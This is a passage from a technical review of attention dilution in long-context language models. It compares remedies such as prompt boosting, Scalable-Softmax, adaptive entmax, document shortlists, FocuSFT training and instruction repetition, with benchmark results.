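Serval's task also tested retrieval directly, since the model had to recognise repeated codes. The model's late errors could come from competition among a growing number of similar codes or from greater distance. Serval did not vary the number of codes and the distance separately.

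## What restores attention to the input, and at what cost?

The best evidence that dilution causes failures comes from small models tested on texts far longer than those they were trained on. Sharpening their attention as the text grows, or removing most of the competing text, restores much of their ability to retrieve information. Boosting a prompt's influence, restating it or training a model to attend to its context also helps, but this is weaker evidence because extra emphasis would probably help whatever the cause of the failure.

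If dilution causes a failure, reversing it should help little in a short text, where the input has lost little attention, and more in a long one. A remedy that helps only because it emphasizes the input could work at any length. Comparing a remedy's benefit across lengths is therefore a useful check, but it isn't decisive. A model that is already near-perfect on short texts has little room to improve on them, so a remedy could help more on long texts even if dilution isn't the cause.

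### Boosting the prompt

The boost that Xiang used to test the cause of fading can also be used in practice at lower strengths. At strength $s$, it multiplies each prompt token's softmax numerator by $((q+1)/P)^s$, where $q+1$ is the number of tokens so far and $P$ is the prompt's length. For a 28-token prompt followed by 1,024 tokens, a strength of 0.5 multiplies the numerators by about 6. If all scores were otherwise equal, the prompt's share of attention would rise from 2.7% to about 14%.

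In trained Pythia-160m, this strength lowered the decay exponent $\alpha$ by 0.17 to 0.25 and raised perplexity by 2.6%. Half that strength lowered $\alpha$ by 0.07 to 0.11 and raised perplexity by 0.7%. The increase in perplexity also depends on whether the prompt is relevant to the text that follows. In a preliminary run on three scenes, the full-strength boost raised perplexity by 14.0% on unrelated human-written text and by 8.3% on text the model had written from the prompt.

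Xiang then told Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to answer only in French and had it write 2,048 tokens. Without a boost, 31% of the outputs were entirely in French, compared with 94% with a boost of strength 0.5. For the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, boosting raised the share from 84% to between 94% and 100%. But the share of its outputs that mentioned the instruction in their second half also rose, from 19% to between 56% and 69%. Much of this was filler after the story had ended, because the test forced the model to keep writing.

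A constant boost with the same average strength worked as well on the 1.5B model and caused less of this echoing. Xiang concludes that the extra attention to the instruction matters, not the shape of the boost. This result is consistent with dilution, because a constant boost also raises the prompt's score margin and so delays the fall in the prompt's share of attention. The two boosts also differ little over the lengths tested. At a strength of 0.25, the growing boost's multiplier increases by a factor of only 1.8 between 200 and 2,000 tokens.

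A second test used eight-turn conversations in which the user kept asking in English for the next chapter of a story, with 32 conversations per condition. The 1.5B model stayed in French throughout 25 conversations without a boost, 27 and 29 with growing boosts of strength 0.1 and 0.25, and 27 and 28 with the matching constant boosts. Differences of two to four conversations could easily be chance, and Xiang calls them trends. Replies also became about 10% shorter.

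If the improvement is real, some of it probably comes from extra emphasis on the system prompt. Without a boost, the model's replies were 90% French in the first turn. With the stronger growing boost, they were 96% French in the last three turns, but only reversing the loss over the conversation would have returned them to about 90%. The same doubt applies to split-softmax, which also raises attention to the system prompt.

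### Sharpening attention as the text grows

Nakanishi's Scalable-Softmax treats all tokens alike. It multiplies every attention score by $c\ln n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens and $c$ is a learned constant. A score margin of $m$ then becomes $cm\ln n$, and since $e^{cm\ln n}=n^{cm}$, a token with that margin over $n$ equal rivals gets this share of the attention:

$$\frac{n^{cm}}{n^{cm}+n}.$$

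The shares below compare this with an ordinary softmax that starts from the same point:

| Scores | 100 rivals | 10,000 rivals | 1,000,000 rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax, margin of 6.9 | 91% | 9% | 0.1% |
| Scaled, $cm=1.5$ | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |
| Scaled, $cm=1$ | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Scaled, $cm=0.5$ | 9% | 1% | 0.1% |

The factor $\ln n$ therefore offsets the growing number of competing tokens only if $cm$ is at least 1. Below that, the share still falls, though more slowly than in an ordinary softmax. Scaling also magnifies every other difference between scores, so if a recent sentence outscores the source, scaling shifts attention further toward the recent sentence.

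*Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, an ICLR 2026 conference paper, examines what goes wrong when attention scores are scaled too little or too much. In its simplest model, every token's vector has length 1 and the same similarity $\rho$ to every other token's vector. Queries, keys and values all equal these vectors, and scores are similarities multiplied by $\gamma\ln n$. A token's similarity to itself exceeds its similarity to any other token by $1-\rho$, so the critical value is $\gamma=1/(1-\rho)$.

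If the scaling is too weak, attention becomes uniform as $n$ grows, so every output is nearly the same average and the layer erases the differences between tokens. If it is too strong, each token attends only to itself and the layer moves no information between tokens. For $\rho=0.5$, the critical value between these two regimes is 2. In a layer without a residual connection, the similarity between two tokens rises from 0.5 to 1 below this value, rises to 0.8 at it, and stays at 0.5 above it. Residual connections reduce this rise in similarity. The gradient behaves in a similar way, and attention's contribution to it nearly vanishes when the scaling is too weak.

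The same paper shows that $\ln n$ remains the right order when similarities vary. Under further assumptions, a middle range of $\gamma$ lets each token attend to a few relevant others. But in this model every token's best match is itself, so the analysis can't establish whether a trained head, halfway through a translation, gives the right German sentence a large enough margin for scaling to work.

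### Giving irrelevant tokens no weight

A softmax weight is never exactly zero, so many irrelevant tokens can add up. Vasylenko and colleagues replaced softmax with *entmax*, which cuts off low scores. In the version they used, the weight of token $j$ is

$$a_j=\max\left(0,\ \tfrac12 s_j-\tau\right)^2,$$

where the threshold $\tau$ makes the weights sum to one. A token that outscores every rival by 2 gets all the attention, however many rivals there are. With softmax, the same margin over 10,000 rivals gives it 0.07%. If the margin over equal rivals is only 1, the token's entmax share still never drops below a quarter.

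The danger is that entmax discards tokens the model needs. Vasylenko and colleagues therefore also tested an adaptive version, in which each head learns how to rescale its scores with length. They trained models with 420 million parameters on sequences of 2,048 tokens and had them find a fact in a longer text. These are the accuracies in percent, for a simple and a harder version of the test:

| Attention | Simple, 2K tokens | Simple, 8K | Simple, 16K | Harder, 4K | Harder, 8K |
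|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 99.4 | 11.4 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 0.0 |
| Scalable-Softmax | 99.8 | 92.0 | 75.2 | 64.4 | 14.8 |
| Entmax | 99.8 | 21.6 | 1.2 | 64.8 | 7.2 |
| Adaptive entmax | 100.0 | 99.8 | 97.4 | 83.2 | 25.4 |

Both methods that adjust to length helped most on long texts, as expected if dilution caused the failures. Entmax without the adjustment was hardly better than softmax at 16K, so a cut-off alone isn't enough. Softmax was nearly perfect at the training length, so these results concern only lengths the models weren't trained on. Scores may also change at those lengths for reasons unrelated to the number of tokens.

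Adaptive entmax lost little accuracy in ordinary use. Compared with softmax, it was 3.4 points more accurate at predicting the last word of a passage and 1.3 points less accurate on questions about everyday physics. The larger obstacle is that a developer has to train a model with the new attention. Vasylenko and colleagues trained theirs from scratch.

They also tested copying, which is closer to translation because the model needs an early input throughout a long output. The models had two layers and trained on sequences of length 64. At 64 times that length, the softmax model still copied 85.5% of sequences without error, so a head that can identify exactly which input token comes next can evidently withstand a great deal of dilution. At that length, Scalable-Softmax raised the share to 95.8%, while adaptive entmax reached only 86.6%. Plain entmax had already fallen to 0.2% at 16 times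 the training length, perhaps because it gave zero weight to tokens that the model still had to copy.

### Retrieval from a million tokens

*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (July 2026) applied several remedies to one model, Qwen3-0.6B. The researchers trained it to read a collection of documents, then a query, and write the four-digit code of the document that answers the query. They trained it on 256 documents at a time and tested it on up to 10,000, or about a million tokens. The position numbers restarted with each document, so a larger collection did not put the right document further from the query.

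They tried three changes:

- An additive sink, a learned constant in the softmax denominator that lets a head give out less than its full share of attention.
- Scalable-Softmax.
- A shortlist. Layer 16 ranks the documents by their attention scores, and only the top 256 take part in attention from layer 17 on.

These are the percentages of queries for which the model's first answer was right, on web searches (MS MARCO) and on questions that require two documents (HotpotQA):

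| Method | MS MARCO, 500 documents | MS MARCO, 10,000 | HotpotQA, 500 | HotpotQA, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 95.8 | 0.2 | 97.0 | 0.5 |
| Additive sink | 96.5 | 2.5 | 95.0 | 1.0 |
| Scalable-Softmax | 95.5 | 16.5 | 96.5 | 56.8 |
| Shortlist | 96.0 | 18.8 | 98.2 | 78.5 |
| Scalable-Softmax and shortlist | 95.5 | 20.5 | 97.5 | 72.5 |
| Dense retriever | 95.5 | 20.2 | 99.0 | 79.5 |

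(The paper's text gives some of these figures differently, by up to 2 points.)

The dense retriever is a useful baseline because it turns each document into one vector and picks the one closest to the query's vector, so documents never share a softmax. On MS MARCO, it also dropped by 75 points. So most of the decline there comes from more documents resembling the right one, and only the remaining 20 points or so could be due to dilution. On HotpotQA, dilution could account for up to 79 points.

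The paper also reports that Gemini-3-flash, without special training, fell from 95.0% to 16.2% on MS MARCO, and presents this as evidence that the collapse is general. But Gemini stayed within about 4 points of the dense retriever at every size, so its decline could be due almost entirely to the harder task.

The shortlist gives the clearest evidence for dilution in the small model. It kept the 256 documents that the model had ranked highest, including the strongest competitors to the right one, and removed the other 9,744. Accuracy still recovered almost to the level of the dense retriever. Few of the removed documents can have been strong competitors individually, but together they took attention from the right one. However, the model was also trained with 256 documents, so accuracy may have recovered because the shortlist returned the later layers to the number they were trained on.

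The additive sink probably failed because it reduces all of a head's weights by the same factor, so the right document's weight relative to the others stays the same.

The researchers also measured attention in the six heads of layer 19 that do most of the retrieval. The right document's median share of attention fell from 82% among 500 documents to 0.2% among 10,000, and the ratio of its share to that of all the other documents combined fell by a factor of about 2,800. The 20-fold increase in documents accounts for a factor of 20, and the remaining factor of 140 comes from a smaller margin between the right document's attention score and the others' scores.

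Some of that lost margin must come from closer matches among the larger collection's wrong documents. But the right document's highest score also fell, from 25 to 14. The model encodes each document separately, and the right document's keys hardly changed, so the query must have changed. Perhaps earlier layers had already mixed information from too many documents into it. If so, dilution in one layer shrinks the margin in the next, and the factor of 20 understates the effect of dilution.

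The remedies left other problems. On LIMIT, a test with short biographies that list what people like, Scalable-Softmax alone found a correct document among 10,000 for only 1.3% of queries. Adding the shortlist raised this to 13.5%, compared with 2.9% for the dense retriever. Training for retrieval lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 40.2% to 33.6%. Keys and values for a million tokens take up about 101 gigabytes, while the dense retriever's index takes up 20 megabytes. The shortlist does, however, cut the time per query from 4.5 seconds to 0.8.

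### Finding the relevant tokens while writing

Raising attention to the whole prompt is crude when the model needs a different part of it at each step, as in translation. DySCO (2026), which Pei and colleagues list among methods applied while a model is running, raises attention only to selected tokens. At each step, it selects the tokens that *retrieval heads*, the few heads that locate relevant passages in a long text, attend to most.

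Such a method depends on the heads still finding the right passage. In the unmodified model from the million-token study, at least one head in layer 19 ranked the right document first for 98% of queries with 500 documents. This fell to 33% with 5,000 documents and to 8% with 10,000, where there was little left to amplify. With 5,000 documents, the model answered only 18.8% of queries correctly, so the heads held some information that the model did not use.

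### Training a model to attend to its context

Pei and colleagues changed the training with a method called FocuSFT. For each training example, the method first updates a small set of temporary weights twice on that example. It then trains the model on the same example with these weights in place, and discards them afterwards. During training, tokens in the context can also attend to one another in both directions. The method is meant to reduce the attention lost to sinks and favoured positions, not the loss caused by a growing number of tokens.

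In a 4,096-token sample, the share of attention on the context's content rose from 13.5% under ordinary fine-tuning to 41.4%, while the sink's share fell from 30.1% to 0.06%. These figures describe the model during training. At inference, the model uses an ordinary causal mask and no temporary weights.

Accuracy also improved. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B on BABILong, the test that hides simple facts in background text:

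| Training | 4K tokens | 16K | 32K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 70.2 | 47.4 | 33.2 |
| Two-way attention only | 65.4 | 46.0 | 33.0 |
| Temporary weights only | 82.4 | 56.6 | 39.0 |
| FocuSFT (both) | 84.4 | 57.6 | 42.8 |

Pei and colleagues credit the two-way attention with removing the sinks. But two-way attention alone lowered accuracy, and most of the gain came from the temporary weights, so the change in attention may explain only part of the improvement.

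The gain from FocuSFT was also mostly a general improvement at every length, whereas a cure for dilution should help more as length grows. Between 4K and 32K tokens, accuracy fell by 37.0 points after ordinary fine-tuning and by 41.6 after FocuSFT. FocuSFT did slightly better in relative terms, with the model keeping 51% of its 4K accuracy, compared with 47% after ordinary fine-tuning.

Other results were mixed. Accuracy on questions that combine two facts rose from 19% to 31% at 16K tokens, but on questions about a single fact it fell from 57% to 52%. On graduate-level science questions with tools, the score rose from 15.6% to 19.4%. Training took 1.71 times as long, but the method adds no overhead when the model is in use.

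### Restating the input

Users can repeat an instruction without access to the model's attention, and several results in earlier sections show that this helps. A final restatement recovered about half of the loss in the conversations that Laban and colleagues studied, and Serval's reminders corrected a wrong count within two steps.

Repetition does little to offset a large number of competing tokens, though. If a 100-token instruction is followed by 10,000 other tokens and all have equal attention scores, the instruction gets about 1% of the attention. Repeating it once raises its total share to about 2%, whereas Xiang's boost at a strength of 0.5 would raise it to about 9%. If one repetition helps a lot, the benefit must therefore come from something else.

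Repeating an instruction late in the context may help because the copy is recent, and many heads favour nearby text. The second copy may also be better encoded, since each of its tokens can attend to the whole first copy, whereas the causal mask kept the first copy's early tokens from attending to its later ones. A restatement can also supply new information, as Serval's did by giving the correct count. An experiment could separate these effects by comparing a late copy with an extra copy at the start, which adds as many tokens but isn't recent.

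The only direct drawback of repeating an instruction is the added tokens. Repeating a 100-token instruction after every 1,000 tokens lengthens the text by 10%, and the copies also compete for attention with any document the model has to use. Li, Liu and colleagues found that repeating the system prompt also lowered accuracy on MMLU.

### Linear and hybrid attention

Some recent models avoid softmax attention in most of their layers. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) describes Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters and a context window of a million tokens. Of its 93 layers, 69 use linear attention and 24 use softmax attention. Its predecessor used softmax attention in every layer.

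A linear layer stores the past in a matrix $S_t$ of fixed size. In a simplified form, each token updates the matrix and then reads from it:

$$S_t=D_t S_{t-1}+k_t v_t^\top, \qquad z_t=S_t^\top q_t.$$

The diagonal matrix $D_t$ holds decay factors between 0 and 1. The weights don't have to sum to one, so a new token doesn't automatically reduce the weight of an old one. But the layer can still lose an early input through decay. With a factor of 0.999 per token, 37% of a contribution remains after 1,000 tokens and 0.005% after 10,000. A factor of 1 would preserve the contribution, but all later contributions would then accumulate in the same matrix.

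Attention can still be diluted in Kimi K3's 24 softmax layers. These layers also have a *gate*, which can shrink a head's output when that output isn't useful. Rizwan and colleagues cite an experiment by Qiu and colleagues in which a gate cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8% in a model with 15 billion parameters. After Qiu and colleagues extended the context beyond the training length, the model scored 58.8 on RULER at 128,000 tokens with the gate and 31.7 without it.

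This is a large gain, but removing a sink does not stop dilution. Without the sink, the input's share starts higher but falls faster. Rizwan and colleagues also found that the strength of the sink and the bias towards certain positions changed independently in four models with about a million parameters each. The gate did not reproduce its published effect in models that small, so these results are weak evidence about Kimi K3.

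According to Rizwan and colleagues, Kimi K3's developers report benchmark scores at a million tokens but no measurements of attention. Hard distractors can still make a hybrid model less accurate, as they did with Qwen3-Next in *The First Drop of Ink*.
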